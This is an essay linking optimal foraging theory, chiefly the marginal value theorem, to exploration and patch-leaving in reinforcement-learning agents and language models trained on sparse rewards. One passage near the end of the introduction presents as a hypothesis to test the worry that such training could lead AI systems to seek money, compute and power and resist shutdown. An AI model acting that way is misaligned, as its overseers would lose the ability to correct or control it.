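# What optimal foraging theory predicts about exploration in agents trained on sparse rewards

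## Sparse rewards, foraging models and the question that joins them

Optimal foraging theory is the branch of behavioral ecology that uses mathematics to work out how an animal should look for food. Ecologists began building it in the 1960s. Its models cover choices such as which prey to attack, how long to stay at a bush that is running out of berries, and when to prefer an uncertain meal to a sure one. Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score, and gradually shifts toward the actions that scored well. The two fields overlap because a bird in winter and a program in training both have limited time to find rewards, and often start with no information about where those rewards are.

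AI companies train systems on long tasks where the score arrives only at the end, if at all. An animal in a poor habitat faces a somewhat similar problem, and biologists have studied for decades how widely such an animal should search, when it should take risks and how much it should store. If their answers carry over to AI, training on rare rewards might produce systems that take risks and accumulate resources, a pattern AI safety researchers have worried about for other reasons.

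### Reinforcement learning and rare rewards

The agent is the program that acts, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network. The reward is a score, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network to maximize the total of all future rewards. Engineers usually give later rewards less weight, which is called discounting. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity to maximize is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its full value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

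*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains how language models fit the same scheme. The agent's situation is the text so far, its action is the next word or piece of a word, and a checking program gives the reward once the answer is complete. A long conversation can involve more than 10,000 actions, while the famous game-playing systems of the past decade needed 250 to 3,000.

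A reward is sparse when it is zero on almost every step and arrives only on rare events, such as finishing a task. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and gives a reward of 1 if all 20 are correct and 0 otherwise. An agent that flips a coin each time succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ tries, or about once in a million. After 10,000 tries, it has roughly a 1 percent chance of having seen any reward. The task is hard because 19 correct choices get the same reward as none, so a failure doesn't show which choice to change. If each correct choice got its own point, a single try would reveal the whole answer, even though the task would be just as long.

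Researchers build test environments on this plan, such as BinaryChain, which *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses at lengths of up to 20. A common kind of agent follows its current best guess most of the time and occasionally acts at random. On BinaryChain, such an agent does worse than one that always acts at random until it finds the first reward, because its best guess is not yet based on any reward.

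Finding the reward once also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to reach it reliably. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested several learning algorithms on DeepSea, a grid where the only reward lies at the end of a sequence of correct moves. Each run had 12,000 tries. At a depth of 14, a standard algorithm called A2C reached the reward at least once in 12 of 15 runs, but its aggregate success rate in the last fifth of training was zero. Random play found the reward in 75 of 100 runs, while two of the other algorithms found it in only 5 and 6 of 15 runs.

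Language models have an advantage because they already know a great deal when they reach this stage of training, but they face the same problem when that knowledge runs out. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do so after a long period without improvement, while a model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned. The second model was also much smaller, so the results give only a rough idea of how low the starting rate can be. They argue that rewarding partial progress can teach a model to do things it almost never did before.

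On hard problems, most early training can be wasted. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) describes training on 20,830 math problems that a small model could rarely solve. The algorithm compared four answers to each problem and reinforced the better ones. At the start, all four were wrong 85 to 97 percent of the time, so the algorithm had no better answer to reinforce.

### What a foraging model contains

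*Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1990) divides a foraging model into a decision, a currency and constraints. The decision is what the animal controls. The currency is what the modeler assumes the animal maximizes, usually its long-run rate of energy gain. The constraints are whatever limits the animal, such as being unable to search while it eats.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model predicts which prey a bird will eat. The bird finds a large beetle after every 15 seconds of searching, on average, and spends 5 seconds eating it for a gain of 10 joules. If it eats only large beetles, it gains 10 joules every 20 seconds, or 0.5 joules a second. A small beetle yields 2 joules for 5 seconds of eating, or 0.4 joules a second. Stopping for one lowers the bird's average, so the model predicts that the bird will ignore small beetles, however common they are. If large beetles become so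 scarce that finding one takes 45 seconds, the average from large beetles alone falls to 0.2 joules a second, and the bird should eat every small beetle it meets.

The other classic model addresses how long an animal should stay in a patch, a local food source whose yield falls as the animal uses it. The marginal value theorem says that the animal should leave when the current yield has fallen to the long-run average of the whole environment.

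Both models assume that the forager already knows everything relevant, including what each kind of prey yields and how often it turns up, and that only average intake matters. Because the forager has nothing to find out, the classic models predict no exploration. Because only the average matters, they also predict no preference between a steady meal and a highly uncertain one with the same average. Predicting exploration or gambling requires later models that drop these assumptions, and the predictions depend on what replaces them.

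The classic models predict exact numbers poorly. Stephens reports that he and a colleague found 11 clear quantitative fits in 125 studies, though about 64 percent of those studies had not set out to test exact numbers. The looser predictions hold up much better. In almost every case checked, animals stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away. They also tend to choose the more profitable prey, but the all-or-nothing rule in the beetle example consistently fails.

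Natural selection favors animals whose habits bring in more food, and the model works out what the best habits would achieve. It is not a theory of what an animal wants, and the bird need not calculate anything. Stephens points out that the marginal value theorem gives a mathematical condition, not a procedure for measuring and comparing yields. A bird that left after a minute without a catch might come close to satisfying that condition. *Irrational choice and the value of information* defends optimality models on the same ground. The objection that animals can't do the calculations is a fair criticism of an account of how they decide, but it doesn't undermine a prediction of what selection produces.

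The same caution applies to trained agents. Training selects policies by the reward they earn, but a policy that earns a lot of reward may or may not contain anything like a desire for it.

Applying foraging theory to trained agents can also change its predictions. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) turned the patch model into a training environment, where a simulated agent moves between two patches that yield less reward the longer it stays. Reward replaces energy, and the agent's speed and sensors are the constraints. But the agent maximizes discounted reward, while the marginal value theorem assumes a forager maximizes its long-run average, so the agent's best strategy is to stay longer than the theorem prescribes. An agent that departs from the theorem's prediction may therefore just be optimizing a different objective.

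### Two places where exploration can sit

Exploration means acting to find out about options instead of taking the one that now looks best. In reinforcement learning, it can come from the training algorithm, which might force occasional random actions or add an exploration bonus, an extra training reward for novelty or surprise. It can also be part of the policy that training produces, as a learned habit of gathering information before settling on a course of action. Only the policy is deployed, although the forced random actions and bonuses used in training affect which behaviors the agent found and learned.

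An agent can explore a lot during training and not at all afterward. On the 20-choice task, it might need a million random tries to find the answer, but once it has learned the answer, it plays the same 20 moves every time.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to play slot-machine games and to cross a small grid with holes in it. The training data came from random play, and the model received no extra reward for exploring. It still learned to try various options before settling on one, provided that each game repeated often enough and that it could remember earlier rounds. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play, it scored 0.67 on the grid when each layout lasted 30 rounds on average, but about zero when the layout changed after every round. Cutting its memory to a sixteenth also reduced the score to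 zero. Some runs never found the goal, and others found it early and stopped exploring.

Those conditions don't include rare rewards. The slot machines gave rewards often, and the model still learned to explore them, because what it learned in one round was useful in the next.

Sparse reward can matter when the target keeps moving. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes a virtual rat that hunts for treats in a circular arena and learns when to switch between purposeful movement and random wandering. All four versions of the rat found some treats when they were close to the start, but only the version with the switch succeeded when they were far away. In a sparse-reward maze, the agent in *METTA* (2026) learned to search broadly in its first attempts and head more directly for the goal in later ones, while two rival designs kept repeating similar routes. In all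 these cases, the agent lacked some information at the start of each new task and had a chance to use what it found.

### Three things called risk

Biologists who study risk-sensitive foraging use "risk" to mean variance. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* gives the standard case, in which one option always yields one unit of food and the other yields two units or nothing with equal probability. Both options average one unit, so an animal that prefers the second is seeking variance risk, the spread in a payoff whose average is fixed.

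Other biologists use "risk" to mean the chance of death, damage or irreversible loss. *Foraging Decisions in Risk-Uniform Landscapes* (Eccard and Liesenjohann, 2008) is about animals that trade food against safety from predators. A vole that feeds in the open may get the same amount of food every night, with no variance, but an owl could still kill it.

Another problem is not knowing the odds. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* illustrates this with dice. Someone who needs a 1 from a six-sided die knows that the chance is one in six, but can't calculate the chance if the number of sides is unknown. Exploration helps a gambler learn the odds, so it is useful only when the gambler doesn't already know them.

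An agent that guesses in the 20-choice task has one chance in a million of being rewarded, but the correct sequence is fixed, so an agent that knows it wins every time. Reward is rare only because the agent doesn't know the sequence. Searching can therefore help, whereas it can't in a lottery, where reward depends on luck. An argument that rare rewards favor exploration thus doesn't show that they favor gambling, and neither argument addresses danger yet.

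### The claims under test

The suspicion that rare rewards lead to power-seeking rests on five claims:

1. Rare reward makes exploration pay.
2. Rare reward makes gambling pay, in the sense of choosing options with high variance.
3. Reserves, meaning resources kept for later use, raise the chance of getting the reward.
4. Training instils these tendencies in a form that carries over to new settings.
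5. The result is a drive for power, meaning the ability to reach many different outcomes.

No known work derives this whole chain from foraging theory. The theory can help determine whether and when exploring, gambling and storing are beneficial. Experiments on trained agents are needed to find out whether training turns these behaviors into general habits, since an optimal strategy for one environment may be useless in the next. The step from storing resources to seeking power also needs a separate argument, because a squirrel can store plenty of food without trying to control the forest.

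People worry about that last step because money, access and computing power help with almost any goal, so an AI system might pursue them, and resist shutdown, whatever its designers intended. If the system were also more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to take back control.

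## When to leave a depleting source: the marginal value theorem

The marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, mostly predicts that an animal that already has a food source will roam less where food is scarce. The claim that rare reward makes exploration worthwhile suggests that the animal would roam more.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a bird arrives at a bush full of berries. It eats quickly at first, then more slowly as the remaining berries get harder to find. When it leaves, it flies for a time τ, eating nothing, and reaches another bush just like the first. Let g(t) be the total it has eaten after a time t in one bush. Each round of eating and flying lasts t + τ and brings in g(t), so the bird's long-run rate of intake is

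R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

A bird that leaves very early spends most of its life flying, and one that leaves very late spends it picking over bare twigs. To find the best t in between, differentiate R:

R′(t) = [g′(t)(t + τ) − g(t)] / (t + τ)²

This is zero when

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The left side, g′(t), is the bush's current yield. The right side is the bird's average yield over the whole round, including the flight. Staying another second raises the average only if the current yield is above that average. The bird should leave when the current yield has fallen to the average, because the yield keeps falling and every further second would lower the average.

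*A random walk on Area Restricted Search* (2020) describes a drawing that gives the same answer. Time is on the horizontal axis, with the bird's arrival at the bush at zero, and the curve g(t) rises and flattens out. The bird left the previous bush at −τ, to the left of zero on the axis. A straight line from there to any point on the curve has a slope equal to the average rate the bird would get by leaving at that point's time. The steepest line that still reaches the curve only just touches it, at the best time to leave. With a longer flight, the line starts further left, is flatter, and touches the curve later.

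Real habitats contain good and bad patches. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013) say in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* that the forager should then leave every patch when its yield drops to the same threshold, the average rate for the whole habitat. So it stays longer in some patches than in others, and it should leave the worst ones as soon as it arrives. The drawing can't be used to find the leaving times here, because the average rate depends on those for all the kinds of patch at once.

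### A worked example

Suppose a fresh patch yields 1 unit per step and the yield decays as exp(−λt). The total gain is then g(t) = (1 − exp(−λt))/λ. Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives

exp(λt) = 1 + λ(t + τ)

With λ = 0.01, the yield falls by about 1 percent per step. If travel takes 50 steps, the forager should stay about 86 steps, since exp(0.86) and 1 + 0.01 × (86 + 50) are both about 2.36. It then leaves when the yield has fallen to 42 percent of its starting value. If travel takes 100 steps, it should stay about 115 steps and leave at 32 percent.

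Habitats can be poor for reasons other than distance. The table compares the first habitat with three worse ones. Yields are percentages of what a fresh patch gives in the first habitat.

| Habitat | Best stay, in steps | Yield on leaving | Patches visited per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel takes 50 steps | 86 | 42% | 7.4 |
| Travel takes 100 steps | 115 | 32% | 4.7 |
| Travel takes 50 steps, every patch yields half as much | 86 | 21% | 7.4 |
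| Travel takes 50 steps, every patch runs out twice as fast | 57 | 32% | 9.3 |

In all three of the worse habitats, the forager should accept a lower yield before it moves on, because the yield at which it leaves equals the habitat's average, and a worse habitat has a lower average. Most readers will expect the opposite, that a hungry forager in a poor place should give up on a source sooner.

How long a forager stays in a patch depends on how the habitat is poor. It stays longer when patches are farther apart. Halving every yield doesn't change the stay, because it halves both sides of the equation. Calcagno and colleagues prove this for any gain curve when all the patches are alike. They also show that if only the other patches get worse, the forager should stay longer in the one that didn't. The forager moves more often only in the last row of the table, because each patch there is soon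 exhausted.

An agent whose rewards are rare because the sources are far apart should move between them less often than one whose sources are close together, so scarcity alone is not a reason to move more often. The agent with distant sources spends a larger share of its time traveling, 47 percent against 37 percent in the example, but only because each trip is longer.

### What the rule takes for granted

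The forager in this model knows the average rate for its habitat before it starts. *Attentive monitoring of multiple video streams driven by a Bayesian foraging strategy* (2014) calls such foragers omniscient and adapts the theorem to decide when software should switch between video feeds. How a real animal could learn the average is a separate problem, and learning it has its own drawbacks.

The model also assumes that the forager visits many patches in sequence. A bird with one bush in reach and an hour of daylight left has no long run over which to average its intake. The model requires each patch to give diminishing returns as well. If a patch yielded food at a constant rate, that rate would always exceed the average, which includes travel time, and the forager should never leave.

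In the model, the forager cannot die, and it finds new patches at random, always full. Zeraati (2025) criticizes the assumption that a patch refills as soon as the forager leaves it. If patches refill at realistic speeds, knowing the average rate is no longer enough to make the best decision, and the forager needs a complete model of its environment.

These assumptions rule out an agent that has never found a reward. In the task of 20 choices between left and right, the agent's current yield and average yield are both zero before its first success, wherever it has been. The equation becomes 0 = 0, which every leaving time satisfies, so the theorem does not determine when this agent should leave.

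The theorem is of little use after the first success either. The correct sequence gives the same reward each time, so the source never depletes and the best policy is to repeat the sequence forever. The theorem applies to an agent that knows of several sources, each of which runs down with use. Its prediction that scarcity favors staying put is therefore not a reason for an agent that has found nothing yet to avoid searching widely.

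### Tests on animals and people

In 1977, Cowie ran one of the first quantitative tests, on great tits, which are small woodland birds. The birds fed in an aviary with several patches that all started with the same amount of food, and Cowie varied the time and effort needed to travel between patches. The birds stayed longer in each patch when travel was harder, as the theorem predicts. The exact times fitted less well. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reports that some stays were longer than predicted and others shorter, though longer ones were more common.

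According to the textbook site Stewart Calculus, Cibula and Zimmerman changed the distances between flowers in natural populations in 1984 and found that bumblebees spent longer on each flower when the next was farther away.

Researchers usually test the theorem in people with a computer game. *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (Constantino and Daw, 2015) introduced a popular one, in which the player chooses between harvesting an apple tree again, for fewer apples than last time, and waiting while the game moves to a fresh tree. A later study, *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, used the same game. The trip between trees took 6 or 12 seconds, and each harvest yielded 88% or 94% as many apples as the one before. Players spent six and a half minutes in each of the four combinations and received money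 for their apples.

Constantino and Daw's players broadly followed the theorem, leaving a tree when its yield fell below a threshold that depended on how rich the environment was. But they tended to set the threshold too low, so they stayed at each tree too long to maximize their earnings.

That error is very common. Nonacs reviewed 26 studies that allowed a comparison with the predicted times, and the animals missed the prediction in 23. On average, they stayed too long in 19 of these and left too early in two, and in the other two they made both errors about equally often. Seven further studies also conflicted with the theorem, but Nonacs could not determine in which direction.

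The size of the error varies widely. Bluegill sunfish moving between four patches in a pond stayed 4 to 157 percent too long on average, depending on conditions. In one laboratory experiment, 11 of 12 starlings left when the theorem predicted. Nonacs used the original studies' calculations unchanged, so some of the misses may reflect wrong predictions rather than the animals' behavior. But random errors in the predictions would not put 19 of 23 misses in the same direction.

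Some birds also respond to the length of their last trip between patches, which the theorem treats as irrelevant. Starlings stayed longer in a patch after a long trip, and pigeons also reacted to the latest trip instead of the average. A bird with perfect knowledge would ignore the last trip, but using it might be reasonable for a bird that is still estimating how far apart the patches are.

### Why foragers stay too long

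Nonacs's own explanation is that animals must consider more than food, above all predators. In his simulation, each patch had 20 hiding places and held 4, 8 or 12 prey. Predators lay in ambush in some patches. The longer a forager had survived in a patch, the less likely a predator was hiding there, so the chance of an attack started at 10 percent per step and fell quickly. Each move to a new patch added a 5 percent chance of death. The simulation calculated the best decision for every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and danger, and compared these decisions with following the marginal value theorem.

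When survival was the goal, foragers that followed the theorem achieved only 21 percent of the fitness of those that followed the best strategy, which was to stay longer. They achieved 98 percent when the danger was the same at every moment in every patch and travel added none. Danger alone therefore made little difference, and staying longer helped because a forager became safer by staying where it was.

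This could well explain why wild animals stay too long, and perhaps why laboratory animals do, if they keep habits their ancestors evolved outdoors. It is a less natural explanation for people who stay too long at a virtual apple tree.

Impatience may also explain why foragers stay too long. The current patch offers rewards now, while the next one offers them only after a trip, so a forager that undervalues delayed rewards will overstay. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* tested this by giving rats both foraging problems and direct choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Earlier attempts to predict foraging from such choices had worked poorly. In these experiments, the rats showed similar impatience in both settings, and a single model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, explained both sets of results. In this model, any reward that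 isn't immediate loses some of its value because it is delayed at all, and more with each unit of delay. Discounting also lengthens the best stay for the simulated agents that Wispinski and colleagues trained, although the designers chose the discounting for those agents.

A third possibility, raised by Scholey, Apps and Humphries (2026) in *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, is that foragers stay too long to compensate for randomness in when they leave. They reanalyzed data from 39 people in one game, 29 in another, and 8 rats. The theorem implies that a forager in identical circumstances will always leave at the same moment, but none of the people or rats did. A model in which the chance of leaving rises as the reward falls was enough to explain how much their leaving times varied.

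In the worked example with a travel time of 50 steps, leaving 20 steps early reduces the forager's income by 1.8 percent, while leaving 20 steps late reduces it by 1.2 percent. If its timing is always off by 30 steps, early or late with equal probability, it does best by aiming for about 93 steps instead of 86. But the result depends on the kind of randomness. A forager with the same chance of leaving at every step does best with an average stay of only about 71 steps, so noise can also produce the opposite error. The losses are also small enough that selection, or training, might do little to correct moderate overstaying.

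Harhen and Bornstein (2023) argue in *Overharvesting in human patch foraging reflects rational structure learning and adaptive planning* that people stay too long because they are still working out what kind of environment they are in. Their participants dug for gems on a series of planets, which were rich, neutral or poor depending on how fast their mines ran down. In their model, the player compares how fast a mine runs down with earlier mines to infer which type it is and how many types there are. While the player is unsure, predictions about the next planet are unreliable, so the model gives future rewards less weight. This makes leaving look worse, so the player keeps digging.

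Overstaying caused by uncertainty looks like impatience, but it should decrease as the uncertainty shrinks, whereas an impatient player would stay too long even with complete knowledge of the game. On this account, overstaying is a mistake only by the standard of a forager that knows everything. An earlier paper, *Structure learning as a mechanism of overharvesting*, tested a further prediction and found that people's harvesting did depend on the order in which an environment became more or less volatile. The paper questions whether the marginal value theorem is the right optimum to compare people with.

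Other evidence on learning is mixed. Players in *BitterBuster*, a virtual-world foraging game, raised their average reward rate from 0.078 in the first round to 0.117 in the third, and both leaving early and lingering reduced their reward. That fits a learning account, although practice could also have improved their play in other ways. Nonacs reports that blue jays stayed too long in empty patches, and even longer when fed beforehand, which counts against the idea that they were simply underestimating the rest of the habitat. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* compared 52 people with 18 gerbils and found overstaying only in the people, even though they had been told that searching exhaustively would hurt their results. The comparison is loose because the two species had different tasks, but it makes a single cause for all species less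 likely.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the experiments so far don't show how much each contributes. In the wild, danger is the strongest explanation, at least where predators lie in ambush. For people playing games, impatience and uncertainty are both plausible. To tell them apart, researchers need to check whether players overstay less once they know the environment well.

In *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026) studied how long is too long to stay when foragers can choose where to go next. Participants played a 30-minute game with three treasure islands. Each harvest took 3 seconds and yielded on average 12 percent less than the one before, and a trip between islands took 10 seconds. The starting value of each island drifted over time, so players had to remember which had been good lately. To leave, they picked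 one of two boats, each of which went to its usual island 80 percent of the time and to the other one 20 percent of the time.

The 127 players in the analysis followed the theorem's basic logic. They were more likely to stay when the next harvest looked good and less likely when their overall average was high. But they also left sooner when the other two islands had been rich than when they had been poor, which the theorem doesn't allow for because it uses a single average. This effect was stronger in players whose choice of boats showed more planning, and it appeared again in a second group of participants.

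In simulations, using this information improved performance. For players who chose fairly consistently, the best threshold weighted the other islands about 30 percent and the overall average 70 percent. Players whose decisions to stay or leave were very random did best by ignoring the overall average.

Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck (2021), in *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior*, had already found that people leave a site earlier, while it is still yielding more, when they can choose where to go next. The sites refilled at different speeds, and participants who could choose went to the fast ones more often and earned more overall. A forager that knows of a better site nearby should leave sooner than it would if it considered only its long-run average. One that knows the nearby sites are poor has good reason to stay, even if an observer who looks only at the average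 would call that overstaying.

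## How trained agents behave in depleting patches

Trained agents also tend to stay too long in a depleting patch. This is easier to study in agents than in birds or people, because researchers choose how strongly an agent discounts future rewards and can calculate how long it should stay given that discounting.

### Twelve agents and two patches

Wispinski and colleagues built a flat simulated world, 32 meters on each side, with two half-sphere patches, each 4 meters across. An agent earned 1/30 of a point on its first step inside a patch and about 1 percent less on each further step there. It earned nothing outside the patches. When it entered one patch, the other returned to full value. The patches darkened from white to black as they ran down, so the agent could see how much was left.

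The agents learned with MPO, a model-free algorithm, which learns from experience which actions lead to reward but doesn't learn to predict what will happen next in the environment. The researchers trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors, for 120 million steps each. The distance to the patches varied from 5 to 12 meters during training.

In tests, the agents left a patch after 121.7 steps on average and took 57.7 steps to reach the next one. They stayed about 9.6 steps longer for every extra meter between patches. The marginal value theorem predicts longer stays when patches are farther apart, and Cowie found the same pattern in great tits.

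The agents also stayed 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimum, even by a lenient benchmark. Wispinski and colleagues calculated the optimal leaving time from the reward rate each agent actually achieved. An agent that steers badly or overstays earns less, and a lower average rate makes a longer stay optimal. The patches ran down at the same speed as in the earlier worked example, so the same equation applies. With a trip of 57.7 steps, an ideal forager would leave after about 91 steps, about 30 steps sooner than the agents did. By the same equation, staying 122 steps instead of 91 lowers the reward rate by only about 2 percent.

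Like the people and rats in the earlier experiments, the agents left identical patches at different times. The researchers examined one agent's network to find out why. In some of its 256 memory units, activity rose during a visit, and it rose faster on visits that ended early. Neurons in the cingulate cortex of monkeys show a similar pattern. This pattern fits a mechanism in which evidence for leaving builds up until it crosses a threshold, which can approximate the theorem without comparing two rates. But the support for this mechanism is weak. In the example unit, at the step the researchers highlight, the speed of the rise accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in when the agent left.

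### Why discounting lengthens the stay

In the worked example with a 50-step trip, the theorem's optimal leaving time is after 86 steps, when the yield has fallen from 1 to 0.42. Suppose the agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and has reached step 86. It can leave now or harvest once more first. The extra harvest yields 0.42 immediately but delays everything afterward by one step.

Without discounting, a step of delay costs one step of average income. That is also 0.42, so the two options are equally good. With discounting, the delay costs less:

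1. When the agent arrives at a fresh patch, all its future rewards, discounted to that moment, are worth about 56.
2. The agent is still 50 steps away from that patch. Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.61, that future is now worth only about 34.
3. One more step of delay takes 1 percent off this value, or 0.34.

The extra harvest is worth 0.42 and costs 0.34, so the agent should stay. It should leave only when the yield has fallen to 0.34, after about 109 steps. In symbols, an agent with discount factor γ should leave when

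current yield = (1 − γ) × γ^τ × V

where τ is the travel time and V is the discounted value of arriving at a fresh patch. As γ approaches 1, the right side approaches the long-run average and the rule becomes the marginal value theorem. With γ at 0.999, the best stay is about 88 steps, and at 0.98 it is about 140.

Wispinski and colleagues simulated the same choice between leaving now and staying one more step for each agent's discount factor and travel time. On average, agents overstayed the corrected optimum by 0.9 steps, which was not significantly different from zero, compared with 15.8 steps for the uncorrected theorem. Agents with discount factors closer to 1 also left closer to the time the uncorrected theorem predicts. Because the researchers assigned the discount factors, this is good evidence that discounting caused much of the overstaying, although each setting had only three agents.

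The average error is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. Even after the correction, the agents stayed too long at 6 and 8 meters and left too early at 12. They showed no significant error only at 10 meters. Their stays therefore varied too little with distance. Discounting makes it harder to adjust stays correctly, because it lowers the value of a distant patch much more than the value of a near one. In the worked example, doubling the trip to 100 steps raises the best stay from 86 to 115 without discounting, but from 109 to about 166 at a discount factor of 0.99. Since moderate timing errors reduce reward so little, training may have put little pressure on the agents to match that steep rise.

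### Does a model of the world help?

A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability leads agents to leave patches at good times. They compared two model-free algorithms, PPO and R2D2, with DreamerV2, which learns a model of its surroundings and trains on 15-step sequences simulated with that model.

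The agents played a two-dimensional game with two patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, which they saw as small images. The patches ran down at the same rate as in the 3D world. The researchers trained each algorithm three times, for 1.5 million steps, and tested the policy that had earned the most reward in a training episode.

DreamerV2 came near the theorem's prediction on all four maps, though it tended to stay in patches slightly too long on at least three. It took direct routes between patches. PPO overstayed so much that the prediction fell outside the middle half of its results on every map, and it wandered between patches. R2D2 did not learn the task, so the researchers left it out of the tests.

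Fonseca and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that DreamerV2's adaptability comes entirely from its world model, as they claim. Wispinski and colleagues' agents came close to the discounted optimum on average without a world model, though they had 80 times as much training. PPO's score was still rising during its 1.5 million steps, so it might have caught up with DreamerV2 if trained for longer. The experiment may have measured how fast the algorithms learn, and imagined practice can help an agent learn more from each real step.

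The researchers also didn't tune any of the three algorithms. Settings that suit one algorithm can make another perform badly, which could well be why R2D2 failed completely on a task with such frequent rewards. With only three training runs, luck could also have contributed to the gap between DreamerV2 and PPO.

Poor navigation may also explain some of PPO's overstaying. The researchers calculated the best stays, roughly 24 to 40 steps, from the straight-line distance between patches. An agent that wanders for 50 steps between patches should stay about 86 steps, so some of PPO's long stays may have been sensible. Poor navigation can't be the whole explanation, because PPO stayed longest on the map with the closest patches, where it should have stayed for the shortest time. Discounting explains little, since even at a discount factor of 0.99 the best stay on the widest map rises only from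 about 40 steps to 43.

The starting reward of 30 reported by Fonseca and colleagues may be a misprint. They credit the value to Wispinski and colleagues, who used 1/30. They also say that DreamerV2 passed rewards through tanh, a function that levels off at 1. If rewards started at 30, the transformed reward would have barely declined during DreamerV2's first 200 steps in a patch, giving it little reason to leave when it did.

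A fairer test would involve tuning each algorithm separately and training it until its score stopped rising. The results show that DreamerV2 learned this task better than two untuned algorithms, but they don't explain why.

### Learning the average rate

Designers can avoid discounting by using average-reward learning. The agent learns how much better than average its future will be, so each step counts as its reward minus the average reward. A step of travel earns nothing, so it counts as a loss equal to the average. A step in a patch counts as a gain only while the patch yields more than the average, which is the same comparison as in the marginal value theorem.

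The agent still has to estimate the average reward, and how it does this affects when it leaves the patch. In *R-learning in actor-critic model...*, Shuvaev, Starosta and colleagues (2020) used a running average that gives older rewards less weight. They trained small networks to choose between staying and switching, and compared them with thirsty mice.

The mice ran between two water ports. Each drop at a port was 80 percent as large as the one before, and the drops returned to full size after the mouse had visited the other port. In one version, the first drop was 12 microliters throughout some sessions and 18 throughout others. The mice left a port when the drops were larger in the 18-microliter sessions than in the 12-microliter ones, and so did networks trained with either discounting or the running average.

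In a second version, the first drop at each new port was randomly 6, 12 or 18 microliters. The theorem prescribes the same leaving threshold after all three. But after a large first drop, the mice left while the port was still giving relatively large drops. Networks trained with discounting kept a fixed threshold, while those with the running average behaved like the mice. A large first drop raises the running average, so later drops soon seem small by comparison.

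Shuvaev and colleagues fitted both rules to the choices of seven mice, and the running average fitted better. In the best fit, the most recent reward had a weight of 13 percent, and each earlier one counted 13 percent less than the one after it. The activity of dopamine neurons correlated equally well with the error signals of the two kinds of learning, so the recordings did not help to choose between them.

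A running average of reward can also make an agent overstay. The average falls as the patch runs down, so the patch's yield meets it at a lower level than the theorem prescribes. Removing discounting therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will leave on time. A short memory does help in a changing environment, because it lets the agent forget conditions that no longer hold.

To find out what a forager should do when patches refill slowly, Zeraati, Oña Jodar and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Foraging by Learning the World Model*, calculated the best policy for three patches that it visits in a fixed order. Food becomes less likely at a patch with each reward taken and gradually becomes more likely while the forager is away. The best policy satisfies

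V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) − T(s, a) × r̄ + expected V(s′)]

Here s is the current situation, including the state of all three patches, and a is the choice to harvest or leave. The choice brings a reward r(s, a), takes a time T(s, a), and leads to a new situation s′. The long-run average reward, r̄, is the reward the agent forgoes for each unit of time the choice takes.

When refilling took much longer than travel, a forager using the best policy earned substantially more than one using the marginal value theorem, and more than one using the best fixed threshold. The best policy's threshold depended on the state of all three patches. In one example, with maximum reward probabilities of 70, 100 and 30 percent, a forager using the theorem almost skipped the poorest patch, while one using the best policy spent more time there.

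Zeraati and colleagues computed these policies rather than training agents to find them, but their result suggests that a world model should matter most when the forager must keep track of patches it can't see. The experiments with MPO and DreamerV2 are a poor test of that. In the MPO experiment, the other patch was always full on arrival, and in the DreamerV2 experiment, the benchmark was based on the assumption that it was.

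Rewards were also common in all of these experiments. Wispinski and colleagues' agents spent about two-thirds of their steps inside a patch and got a reward on each of those steps. An untrained agent that enters a patch by chance gets a reward at once, and gets more by staying. But in the task of 20 choices between left and right, an untrained agent has almost no chance of a reward. The patch experiments test whether an agent learns when to leave a source it has found, but they don't show how it would search for a reward it almost never sees.

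### Language models that don't leave

Some language models hardly ever leave a patch. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that operated a web browser on ten psychology experiments. In the foraging experiment, the model chose up to 80 times whether to keep harvesting a patch or travel to a new one. The travel cost was high for half of these decisions and low for the other half. Four inexpensive models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, played ten sessions each.

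The models chose to stay on 96 percent of decisions. They did not stay significantly more often when travel was demanding in any of the 32 sessions that allowed a test. On a 100-point scale that combined task completion, performance and these expected patterns, the models averaged between 24.9 and 30.2, while a program that pressed random keys scored 32.6. The random program earned more in the game because it sometimes left.

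These results may have little to do with how the models value a patch. A model that operates a browser sees its own earlier actions, and Fernandez and colleagues note that it readily starts repeating them. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77.7 in its only session. One session is too few to measure its ability, but the score suggests that not all language models fail this way.

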